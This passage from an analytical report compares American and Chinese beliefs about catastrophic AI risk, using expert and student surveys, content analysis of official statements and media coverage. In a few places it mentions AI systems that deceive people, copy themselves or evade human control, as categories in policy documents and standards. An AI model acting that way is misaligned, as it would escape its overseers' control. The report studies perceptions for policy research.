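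Correcting only one side's beliefs may also help less than expected. Suppose American officials learn that Chinese officials fear a catastrophe, but think the Chinese still regard Americans as indifferent. They may then expect China to race out of distrust, and race themselves. Evidence from crisis bargaining suggests that beliefs about the other side's beliefs matter. Dafoe, Zwetsloot and Cebul (2021), in *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining*, argue that when one side seems more resolved, the other may become less so, which strengthens the first side's resolve in turn. In their survey experiment, such beliefs accounted for 40 to 70% of the effect of a reputation for resolve. That percentage shouldn't be applied to AI, because standing firm in a crisis is different from holding back in a race. An experiment on AI could test the idea by telling some participants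 only what Chinese experts believe, and also telling others that Chinese experts have seen the American results.

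## Surveys of what each side says it believes

To check an American's guess about how much Chinese AI experts fear a catastrophe, researchers need a survey of those experts to compare it with. Several large surveys have asked AI researchers about catastrophe, but few of the respondents seem to have worked in China. One survey asked students at two leading Chinese universities about it. Hardly any surveys have reached American or Chinese officials.

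### Open questions and probability questions

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3% named an existential risk.

In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The survey also asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years.

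| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| What one thing most worries you about AI? (O'Donovan and colleagues) | 3% named existential risk |
| How much concern do scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals deserve? (AI Impacts) | 43% to 46% said "substantial" or "extreme" |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction or something similarly bad? (AI Impacts) | 51% said at least 10% |

These results can all be true. A hundred researchers might each put the chance of extinction at 10% and also expect fake videos to mislead voters at the next election. If they all named fake videos as their greatest worry, nobody would name extinction in answer to the open question, even though everyone would give it at least a 10% chance when asked for a probability.

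*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts in late 2025, found that they gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030.

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts' top three concerns varied widely. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, received only 26.8%, compared with the 12.5% each risk would have received if the experts had picked at random. The study counted financial losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, so its probabilities don't show how likely the experts thought human extinction was.

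The choice of question can reverse a perception gap. Suppose a Chinese official guesses that 25% of AI researchers worldwide are seriously worried about extinction. That guess is 22 points above the 3% who named existential risk, but 26 points below the 51% who gave a probability of at least 10%.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for the probability of a catastrophe masks the uncertainty and diversity of opinion that are normal in science. People who write "5%" may also mean something far smaller, though AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the leader of its surveys, argues that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. The *FAQ* concedes that answers don't show how much of the probability is for extinction and how much is for other permanent disasters.

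Neither format measures what researchers want done. About half of the respondents in December 2024 gave at least a 10% chance of disaster, but only 34% said slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Another 34% chose faster progress, and 29% chose the current speed.

### A median that doubled

The previous AI Impacts survey, in October 2023, drew 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. The median answer to the general question about extinction was 5%, half the figure for 2024. This doubling may overstate the rise in concern. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small increase in the share of respondents who give at least 10% can move the median from 5% to 10%.

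The share of researchers who gave at least 10% moved much less than the median. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give separate figures for three versions of the question in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Weighted by the number of respondents, these imply a share of about 47% in 2023, compared with 51% in 2024. An American who guessed a median of 5% would have been exactly right in 2023 and 5 points too low in 2024, though opinion had barely moved. Asking people to guess the share above a threshold would avoid these jumps.

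Small changes in wording can have the same effect. In 2023, one version of the question asked about extinction caused by any AI advances, and another asked about extinction caused by humans' inability to control AI. The second event is narrower, so it can't be more likely than the first, yet its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for the first. Different random groups answered the two versions. In the group asked about the narrower event, 51% gave an estimate of at least 10%, compared with 47% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

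The 2024 answers were also nearly two years old by October 2026. A newer poll by the news outlet Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether AI that can improve itself could plausibly pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% called this very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the first figure would be about 9 points. A "major risk" also need not mean a catastrophe.

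### Who replies

According to AI Impacts, about 4% of the researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues contacted took part, compared with 15% in its own 2023 survey. AI Impacts also says the London-based team excluded about a fifth of completed questionnaires. AI Impacts has an interest in the comparison because it runs the competing survey. Its own response rate fell to 10% in 2024.

Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer the AI Impacts survey. To limit this bias, AI Impacts paid respondents and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". In 2023, about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit when they saw the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median estimate of 5%, the same as the whole sample.

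That last result may be reconcilable with *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Two groups can share a median of 5% and still differ in how many of their members give 20% or 50%. AI Impacts itself says that people who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. If a survey drew its American respondents from safety researchers and its Chinese respondents from engineers, readers could therefore mistake a difference in familiarity for a difference between countries.

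Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. These researchers' views are among those that matter most to a rival government.

### Researchers in China

The AI Impacts surveys come closest to a national comparison when they break down answers by where respondents took their first degree. In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task sooner than those who had studied in North America did. They also gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment. Because researchers who had studied in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average researcher to respond, AI Impacts infers that a fully representative survey would have found more concern.

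Survey answers from researchers with first degrees from Asia are weak evidence about China, because Asia includes India, Japan and South Korea, and many researchers leave it after their first degree. In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). About 39% had a first degree from Asia, but only 12% worked there, so more than two thirds of those with Asian degrees worked elsewhere, even if everyone working in Asia had also studied there.

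Very few of the respondents worked in China. The survey asked only researchers in the United States and China to rate their trust in the two countries' militaries, and 10 of the 126 ratings came from China. The NLP Community Metasurvey reached about the same number of people there.

A survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organization, comes closer to the right group because it asked Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI", a term covering human-level AI and superintelligence. Corvino and Li report that 76% thought strong AI could be achieved, and most thought this would not happen before 2050. They also report that around 90% expected it only after 2120, which is hard to reconcile with the other two figures and needs checking against the original survey. None of these figures measures how dangerous respondents thought strong AI would be.

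No known survey has asked researchers working in China for the probability of an AI catastrophe and reported their answers separately. The available evidence doesn't show whether they are more or less worried than researchers in the United States.

### Students at Tsinghua and Peking universities

Corvino and Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University from 18 to 20 April 2024. They recruited them through each university's Treehole, an online platform open only to its current students, and paid each respondent between 3 and 20 yuan through WeChat. Many graduates of the two universities become influential, but few of the respondents were AI experts or officials yet. Students chose whether to take part, so the sample may overrepresent those who spend time on the platforms.

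The report puts support for government regulation of AI at 31% in the summary and 85.3% in the body. The body figure must be right, because the body also lists 6.03% who disagreed and 8.65% who were neutral or unsure, for a total of almost exactly 100%. The summary seems to have lost the digits before the decimal point. The same thing happened to the share who disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between the United States and China, which is 7% in the summary and 60.7% in the body.

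Corvino and Li compare their results with American polls from 2022 and 2023, including polls by YouGov and the research group Rethink Priorities.

| Item | Chinese students | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Support a six-month pause on large AI systems | 35% | 51% to 61% |
| Oppose such a pause | 43% | 19% to 25% |
| Think AI could threaten the human race | 17% | 44% |
| Have little or no worry about AI's effects on their daily lives | 49% | 72% |
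| Want the government to regulate AI | 85% | 55% to 82% |

The students seem much less concerned than Americans in their answers about a pause and the threat to humanity, but more concerned in their answers about daily life. AI came last in both the Chinese survey and the Rethink Priorities poll when respondents were asked about the most likely causes of human extinction.

 

Among the students, 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm and 7.5% expected the reverse, but the optimists may still have taken the danger seriously. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these researchers gave at least a 5% chance of something as bad as human extinction. The students' answers also depended on the format of the question. Almost 64% rejected the idea that AI could threaten humanity, but when they ranked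 the risks posed by AI, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-place votes.

The comparison with American adults also mixes differences in nationality with differences in education. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites two polls that asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2023, 70% of American voters agreed, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. If students at elite American universities are that much less concerned than the American public, part of the difference between Chinese students and American adults may be unrelated to nationality. Asking students at Harvard and Tsinghua identical questions in the same month would give a better comparison.

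A survey by the Center for Long-Term AI gives some support to the result on a pause. It found that 27.4% of a Chinese sample supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 5.65% supported pausing all research on large models. If nobody chose both options, the total is 33%, close to the students' 35%.

Corvino and Li cite only one cross-national public poll, an Ipsos survey published in January 2022. In it, 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans said that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The poll is only a proxy for expert opinion, it predates the release of ChatGPT, and the question didn't mention catastrophe.

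### Guarded answers

Chinese respondents may say what they think the authorities want to hear. Corvino and Li acknowledge that this was hard to control for. Their survey was anonymous, but students had to supply a WeChat ID to receive payment, and a nervous student might have worried that someone would link the ID to their answers.

A *list experiment* lets people express an opinion without revealing to researchers which individuals hold it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees four ordinary statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "Losing control of advanced AI is a serious risk." Respondents report only how many statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.6, the difference of 0.5 implies that about 50% agree with the sensitive statement. If only 40% agree when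 asked directly, about 10% of respondents seem to be hiding their concern.

The method can't hide a person's opinion on the sensitive statement if they agree with all five, so researchers have to choose ordinary statements where few people would agree with all of them or none of them.

A list experiment also needs a very large sample. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, an experiment on all 1,028 students would have a margin of error of about 12 points, too wide to detect a 10-point difference reliably. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take more than 6,000 respondents. That might be possible with students, but neither country has enough senior AI researchers or officials for a sample that large.

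AI risk may not be sensitive enough to make many students lie. China signed an international declaration on AI safety in 2023, and in July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party's leadership called for a system of AI safety oversight, so expressing concern about AI is not dissent. The leadership also treats AI as one of eight technologies critical to China's modernization, which might encourage optimistic answers. But when the students ranked AI's risks, they most often put surveillance or loss of privacy first. Students trying to please a government that runs an extensive surveillance system would probably have chosen something else.

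Concealment would also have to be very common to explain the whole difference from the American poll. If 44% of the students had really thought that AI could threaten humanity, about six in ten of those who did would have had to hide their view for the survey to find 17%.

Policy questions are more sensitive. Corvino and Li point out that the students' support for regulation and for cooperation with the United States matched their government's preferences. But support for regulation was also high in American polls, so the students may have been sincere. Asking whether China should slow its own AI development, or whether its government could lose control of AI, would be a much stronger test of their candour.

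Americans may also give guarded answers. An employee of an AI company may not want to call the company's main product a threat to humanity, and an official may avoid expressing a concern that the president has dismissed. A list experiment run only in China would correct the Chinese benchmark but leave any similar error in the American one.

### What surveys ask about the rival

Surveys of Americans' views on China's AI usually cover its capability. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that, of 3,488 American adults surveyed in June 2026, 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, and 18% thought the two were about equal. The other questions covered the importance of American leadership in AI and its effect on the gap between rich and poor countries, and no question covered how worried Chinese people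 are.

A third of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure which country was ahead. Even more would probably be unsure how worried Chinese scientists are, because they have used AI products but may never have heard a Chinese scientist speak. A "not sure" option like Pew's would show how many Americans have any belief about Chinese concern.

Zhang and colleagues came somewhat closer in their 2019 survey, which asked how important it was for technology companies and governments to carefully manage various issues over the next ten years, including "reducing risks from US-China competition over AI". Researchers gave this an average of 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 3, well below the 2.52 that the American public had given it in 2018. Respondents with first degrees from China averaged 2.26 and those with first degrees from the US averaged 1.90, but the difference was not statistically significant.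 Each person rated only five of the thirteen issues, so about 200 researchers in total would have rated this one.

A rating like this doesn't show what the respondent believes about the rival. An American might give the issue a 3 because he thinks Chinese developers are reckless, or because he thinks both sides are frightened but neither trusts the other to stop. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that low ratings might come from researchers who took the risk seriously but doubted that careful management by companies and governments would help.

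The survey also asked how much respondents trusted various organisations to develop AI in the public interest. Researchers with American undergraduate degrees trusted the Chinese government, the Chinese military and three Chinese technology companies less than those with Chinese undergraduate degrees did. The Chinese-educated researchers also trusted Western companies more than the American-educated researchers did. These answers don't measure how worried respondents think their counterparts are, since an American can distrust Tencent's motives and still believe that its engineers fear losing control of AI.

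In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 researchers to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Grace and colleagues report that 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". AI Impacts did not specify whose concerns it meant, and Grace and colleagues think respondents may have had the general public in mind. Asking Americans the same question about Chinese scientists' concerns would show whether Americans who know about those concerns dismiss them.

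### The missing surveys of officials

Surveys of officials' views on AI are rare even in the United States. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 and identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI. The earlier study questioned 690 local officials, mainly about adopting technologies such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. Local officials don't negotiate with the Chinese government, so their answers are weak evidence of what US negotiators believe.

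The large surveys of American foreign-policy elites described earlier show that federal officials will sometimes answer questionnaires. Adding a question about AI catastrophe to such a survey would be a cheap way to get an American benchmark. There is no known comparable survey of Chinese officials.

International expert panels do not fill the gap. The 272 experts who rated AI risks in late 2025 included policy advisers and people working in government, but they came from 37 countries, an average of about seven per country. Even if several were Chinese officials, they would be too few to represent Chinese officials as a whole. For now, anyone checking an American's guess about what Chinese officials believe has to rely on what those officials say in public or in meetings.

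## Content analysis of official and expert statements

Officials who won't answer a survey about AI catastrophe still give speeches, issue regulations and post on social media. Researchers can turn these texts into data through *content analysis*, which means deciding in advance what to look for and recording every passage where it appears. The studies below recorded what each side says about the danger itself, not what it says the other side believes.

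### From text to numbers

Researchers first need a rule for choosing documents, such as including every speech on AI that a minister gave in 2026 and the government published. Without one, they tend to collect statements that made the news, which are often the most alarming or the most dismissive. They then write a *codebook* that defines each category and settles doubtful cases. The category "loss of control", for instance, needs a rule on whether it covers rumours spreading out of control online or only AI systems that people cannot stop.

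Two coders then read the same passages separately, ideally without knowing who wrote them, and the researchers compare the results. A simple percentage of agreement is misleading when a category is rare. Suppose each coder finds concern about loss of control in 10 passages out of 100, but only 5 of the passages are the same. They disagree on 10 passages and agree on 90. Two coders who each picked 10 passages at random would agree on 82 on average, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. A statistic called *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

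kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 90% of passages and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Most official documents on AI rarely mention catastrophe, so researchers could report 90% agreement even if their coders disagreed about most of the passages that either had marked.

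### Forty-four American and Chinese documents

Siddiqui and colleagues collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, most of them from 2023 or later. They took government documents from a policy database and a report on AI safety in China, and added white papers and technical reports by companies. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its domestic audience.

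Researchers adapted AGORA, a taxonomy of AI risks and policies from Georgetown University, and applied it line by line, which yielded 241 quotations from Chinese documents and 189 from American ones. They added a category called "dangerous capabilities", which covers help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, persuasion, and AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves. They then graded how far the two countries' documents agreed on each risk.

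| Overlap | Rule | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Most or all of the material shows the same understanding | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability |
| **Moderate** | Some overlap, but also key differences | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity |
| **Weak** | Most of the evidence points to different understandings or emphases | Privacy |

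The "moderate" grade for dangerous capabilities covers very different results. Siddiqui and colleagues found quite strong overlap on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, though the American documents mentioned them more. They found widespread concern about persuasion in the United States but little in China. They also found some Chinese concern about AI systems that copy themselves or evade human control, but far more discussion of this in the United States. An American official who saw only the grade might think the two countries were moderately aligned on loss of control, although the evidence of shared concern about it was thin.

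The comparison between countries is partly a comparison between companies and governments. Company documents supplied 48% of the Chinese quotations but only 12% of the American ones, while the US executive branch supplied 85% of the American quotations. Many of those came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the government has since rescinded. The American quotations therefore mostly reflect the position of an administration that has left office.

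Two of the researchers graded each case of overlap independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate kappa or any other measure of agreement, so readers can't tell how often the two disagreed, or whether other coders would have graded dangerous capabilities "weak".

Even a perfectly reliable grade would measure only the real difference between the two sides' stated views. The study could help supply a benchmark for each country, but it records neither side's estimate of the other's concern. The closest document in the collection is an American order restricting investment in certain foreign technologies. It expresses concern about the cyber capabilities of "countries of concern", which is a belief about what rivals can do, not about how worried they are.

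### Collecting only the worried statements

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), an earlier and looser study, gathered public statements by experts and officials. Wasil and Durgin searched in Chinese for terms such as "artificial general intelligence", "existential risk" and "alignment", and followed a similar procedure in English. They prioritised officials, senior academics and people at leading AI companies, and focused on statements that acknowledged extreme risks. They describe the method as subjective and did not try to characterise the debate over whether such risks are plausible.

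The search found a statement by computer scientists at Peking University that an intelligence explosion would inevitably be catastrophic by default. In the United States, Representative Beyer argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore. The American list also includes Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, because he testified to the US Senate.

These quotations show that people in both countries have expressed such fears, but not how many share them. A researcher could collect the same five worried quotations whether 60 of 100 senior Chinese advisers fear an AI catastrophe or only 6 do. Wasil and Durgin describe the Chinese scholars who have voiced existential fears as an influential minority, but their method could not measure how large that minority is.

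*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo published in July 2026 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is more selective still. MIRI is an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The memo compiles statements that show a Chinese desire to coordinate on AI, and it gives no rule for choosing among them. Yi Zeng, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, appears in four of its twelve entries, so counting entries would count him four times. In the quotations, only scholars mention extinction or existential risk. The officials talk about keeping AI under control, stopping it from becoming a "runaway wild horse", and agreeing on rules.

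The memo is reasonable evidence against the claim that nobody in Beijing raises catastrophe risk. To estimate how worried Chinese officials are, researchers would need to code everything a fixed list of officials said about AI over a fixed period, including their remarks about growth and competition.

### Xi's words in the official text

The memo opens with Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In MIRI's version, Xi said that because AI was progressing so quickly, "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control."

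The quoted words are genuine, but the ellipsis joins two sentences, though this does not change the meaning much. In the official English text of *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) first called for AI to develop "for the positive, for good and for humanity". In the next sentence, he called for precise and effective oversight and for measures to forestall loss of control.

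MIRI presents the passage as a warning that AI could escape human control. In Chinese, Xi used the phrase *fangfan shikong*, "guard against loss of control", without specifying who might lose control of what. Elsewhere in the speech he asked that AI remain "always under human control", which supports MIRI's reading. But he did not mention extinction, catastrophe or superintelligence, or indicate how likely he thought a loss of control was.

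The memo leaves out much of the surrounding text. The first of Xi's four recommendations was to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to develop and apply AI. Immediately after the passage on human control, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". The Associated Press article by Ng and Chan (2026), *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, put that complaint in its first sentence and described it as a rebuke to the United States for restricting technology. A coder who read only MIRI's extracts would conclude that Xi was preoccupied with safety, while one who read only the top of the news story might conclude that his main concern was American restrictions. The full text covers both, along with a good deal about economic growth and aid to developing countries.

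### Coding what each side says the other believes

Xi's call to forestall loss of control is evidence of a first-order belief. To measure second-order beliefs, coders have to look for *attributed beliefs*, views that a speaker ascribes to the other side. "We must not lose control of AI" is not an attributed belief, whereas "the Americans are afraid of losing control of AI" is. A short codebook could have five fields:

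- **Speaker:** the person's name and office.
- **Audience:** domestic, foreign or both.
- **Risk type:** loss of control, misuse, losing the race, or unspecified.
- **Level of concern ascribed:** none, some, high, or not stated.
- **Evidence cited:** a survey, a public statement, a private conversation, or nothing.

Coders should enter "not stated" unless the speaker says how worried the other side is, and should record anything the statement only implies in a separate note. Otherwise they may guess from their own ideas about China or the United States.

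Six official statements from 2026 show how the scheme works. They are illustrations, not a representative sample.

During a summit in Beijing on 14 May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI. He doubted that there would be any talks if China were leading, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. In his July speech, Xi objected to stretching the idea of national security too far and criticised "placing one country's security over that of others", without naming a country.

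On 24 September, the day he held talks with Xi in Washington, Trump wrote online that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (reproduced by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, 2026, in *Trump names superintelligence as one of key topics of talks*). Xi told Trump that their countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to a Chinese foreign ministry account quoted in Hindustan Times' *Trump hails Xi meet as ‘very productive’*.

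Two days later, the ministry said of Trump's decision to call AI "super intelligence" that it "respects the US side's wording" (The Straits Times, *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*). On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that a new dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

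| Speaker and date | Audience | Risk type | Concern ascribed | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bessent, 14 May** | Mainly domestic | Misuse by non-state actors | Not stated (motive: the American lead) | The American lead |
| **Xi, 17 July** | Both | Unspecified | Not stated | None |
| **Trump, 24 September** | Both | Unspecified | Not stated (little concern implied) | None |
| **Xi, 24 September** | Both | Unspecified | Not stated (mistrust implied) | None |
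| **Chinese foreign ministry, 26 September** | Both | None; about a name | Not stated | None |
| **Bessent, 10 November** | Mainly domestic | Shared risks, including misunderstanding | Not stated (some concern implied) | None |

No official in the table says how worried the other side is about catastrophe. Bessent is the most explicit about motive, but in his May remark he said China wanted talks because it was behind. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators similarly said that Washington wanted the AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). Both explanations attribute the other side's interest in talks to its position in the race and leave out fear of the technology, which may also be a motive for either government.

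Trump's post comes closest to showing a perception gap, but this depends on what he meant by leaving superintelligence where it is. He may have been right if he meant that neither government wanted to slow development. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by ChinaTechNews, describes both leaders as rebuffing calls to slow down. But if he meant that China wanted no new safeguards, Xi had contradicted him in July by calling for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems.

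A third possibility is that Trump thought Xi saw nothing to worry about. If coders score no concern as 0, some as 1 and high as 2, they would then give Trump's attribution a 0 and Xi's own statements about control at least a 1, a gap of −1 or −2. On the other two readings, Trump was describing Chinese policy, so coders can't use the post to measure how worried he thought Xi was.

### One dialogue with two names

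US statements about the September summit also attributed a view to Xi, and the Chinese government commented on it almost at once. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". According to the White House, the leaders had also agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name.

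According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The ministry's only comment on the name was that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording. It did not say whether Xi liked the name or had agreed to use it.

A coder should therefore record the claimed agreement on the name as unconfirmed. A government can respect another's wording without adopting it, and it may prefer not to publicly contradict a president days after a friendly visit. The same politeness could leave a more serious mistake uncorrected, so if an American official announced that Beijing was not worried about losing control of AI, Beijing's silence would be poor evidence that the claim was true.

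On 22 September, Trump announced that his administration would use "super intelligence" for AI in general, which also makes keyword searches less reliable. "Superintelligence" used to mean AI far beyond human ability and often came up in discussions of catastrophe. A researcher who counted the word as a sign of alarm would find a sudden rise in official American concern, even though Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, according to The Straits Times. A search for "artificial intelligence" would also start to miss American documents. Coders therefore have to read the passage around the word.

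### Whether strategic words are evidence

Officials often say what helps their country, so a sceptic could object that coding their words measures diplomacy instead of belief. But a strategic statement can still be weak evidence. Suppose an American observer thinks there is a 40% chance that a particular Chinese official is worried about catastrophe. If 90% of worried officials and 70% of unworried ones would publicly call for human control of AI, hearing this official do so raises the chance to:

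0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 46%

Now suppose that half of worried officials, but only a tenth of unworried ones, would divert money from their own projects to research on controlling AI. Seeing the official do this would raise the chance that they are worried from 40% to 77%. The second signal is stronger because it costs the official more, so fewer unworried officials would send it.

Claims about what a foreign counterpart believes need even more caution. When Trump claimed that Xi shared his position, people in the American technology industry were calling for slower AI development. The claim made those calls easier to resist, whether or not Trump believed it.

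Researchers can test for strategic speech by comparing what a speaker tells different audiences. Xi had good reason to sound responsible in Shanghai, since DigiChina's *Forum* describes the conference as a crucial venue for Beijing to pitch an alternative model of AI development. However, his warning also appeared in Chinese. The overseas edition of People's Daily (2026) printed the speech the next day, and the foreign affairs office of Yunnan province posted it in Chinese and English.

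Comparisons of statements to different audiences need to use the same speaker and similar dates. In June, Bessent described China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By 16 September, he was open to discussing "shared risks" with China in talks that weekend (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). He may have changed his tone because the talks were approaching, changed his mind over the summer, or believed both things throughout.

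The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines the views of three senior researchers, mostly through Chinese-language sources on local platforms. Many of these sources are speeches given to exclusively Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad, so they were probably not meant to deceive foreigners. They may still not reflect what the scientists believe, because scientists may avoid contradicting the Communist Party, repeat a message that officials want them to promote, or want to appear farsighted. One of the three, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, is also chief scientist of an AI security company, which gives him a commercial reason to stress the danger.

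Comparing experts' statements with their institutions' safety research helps to assess how strongly the evidence supports their stated concern. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models. He has also called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, but his institute is not a major producer of safety research. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, and his laboratory runs one of China's largest and best safety research programmes. Zhou's stated concern is therefore better supported by his institution's work, although Huang may be sincere and unable to redirect his institute's budget.

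Rules provide another check. A Chinese standard for generative AI, quoted by Wasil and Durgin, tells companies to "pay close attention" to long-term risks and to be cautious with systems that can deceive people or copy themselves. It leaves companies to decide what that caution requires, but its instructions for enforcing political and legal limits on content are much more exact. A company must suspend a user who requests illegal content three times in a row or five times in one day. Siddiqui and colleagues note that in 2024 a Chinese AI safety standard mentioned using AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but that a later draft dropped the passage. They do not explain why, so the deletion is weak evidence that concern had faded.

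American rules can mislead in the same way. Biden's order required companies to notify the government about AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Someone who inferred American beliefs from the order's repeal would conclude that concern had collapsed, when the main change was who held office.

### What Chinese readers see of American fears

Chinese experts learn about American concern partly from Chinese media, so coding that coverage can help explain their second-order beliefs. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) analyzes 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays about advanced AI. The essays were *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy*, *AI 2027* and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. The analyst, then on a fellowship with the Centre for the Governance of AI, classed 85% of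 the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essays' arguments.

US-China competition is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43% of the Chinese sources mentioned it. The share was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18% for Amodei's essay. A financial news provider published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but cut the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a threat. In another translation, a recruitment firm replaced "CCP" with "large state entities".

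A Chinese engineer who read one of these versions would learn that a leading American executive was alarmed about AI, but might not learn that he was also alarmed about the Chinese government. She could judge his fear of AI correctly and still overestimate his willingness to cooperate with Beijing. If she took the four essays as typical of American opinion, she would probably overestimate how worried Americans are. The analyst coded the articles but did not measure readers' beliefs, so these effects are only possibilities.

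The omissions are also poor evidence of what Chinese editors believe. The analyst thinks individual writers and editors probably made the cuts, partly from self-censorship and partly because their readers care more about technology than geopolitics. The original essays are freely accessible in China, and some of the articles discuss the rivalry openly. Neutral coverage doesn't show agreement either, since a journalist can summarise an argument fairly while disagreeing with it.

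An experiment could show whether the cuts affect second-order beliefs. Researchers could randomly assign Chinese AI engineers to read either the full translation of Amodei's essay or the version without the paragraph on the Communist Party. They would then ask both groups how likely American AI executives think a catastrophe is, and what share of those executives would support an agreement with China. If the executives answered the same questions about themselves, the researchers could calculate each group's perception gap and how much omitting the paragraph changed it.

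## Interviews, unofficial dialogues and reporting

An interviewer can ask a Chinese engineer what worries her and what she thinks worries Americans, whereas someone coding a speech can record only what the speaker chose to include. Journalists, researchers and think-tank staff often asked such questions in 2026, but they reached different conclusions about whether Americans overestimate or underestimate Chinese concern about catastrophe risk.

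### Too high or too low

In *China is scared of AI*, a New York Times opinion piece, Chan (2026) complained that AI safety experts too often assume China shares their concerns. In his account, Chinese leaders and company founders rarely describe AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Chinese firms have less computing power, so they expect rapid AI self-improvement to be a long way off, and policymakers seem to agree.

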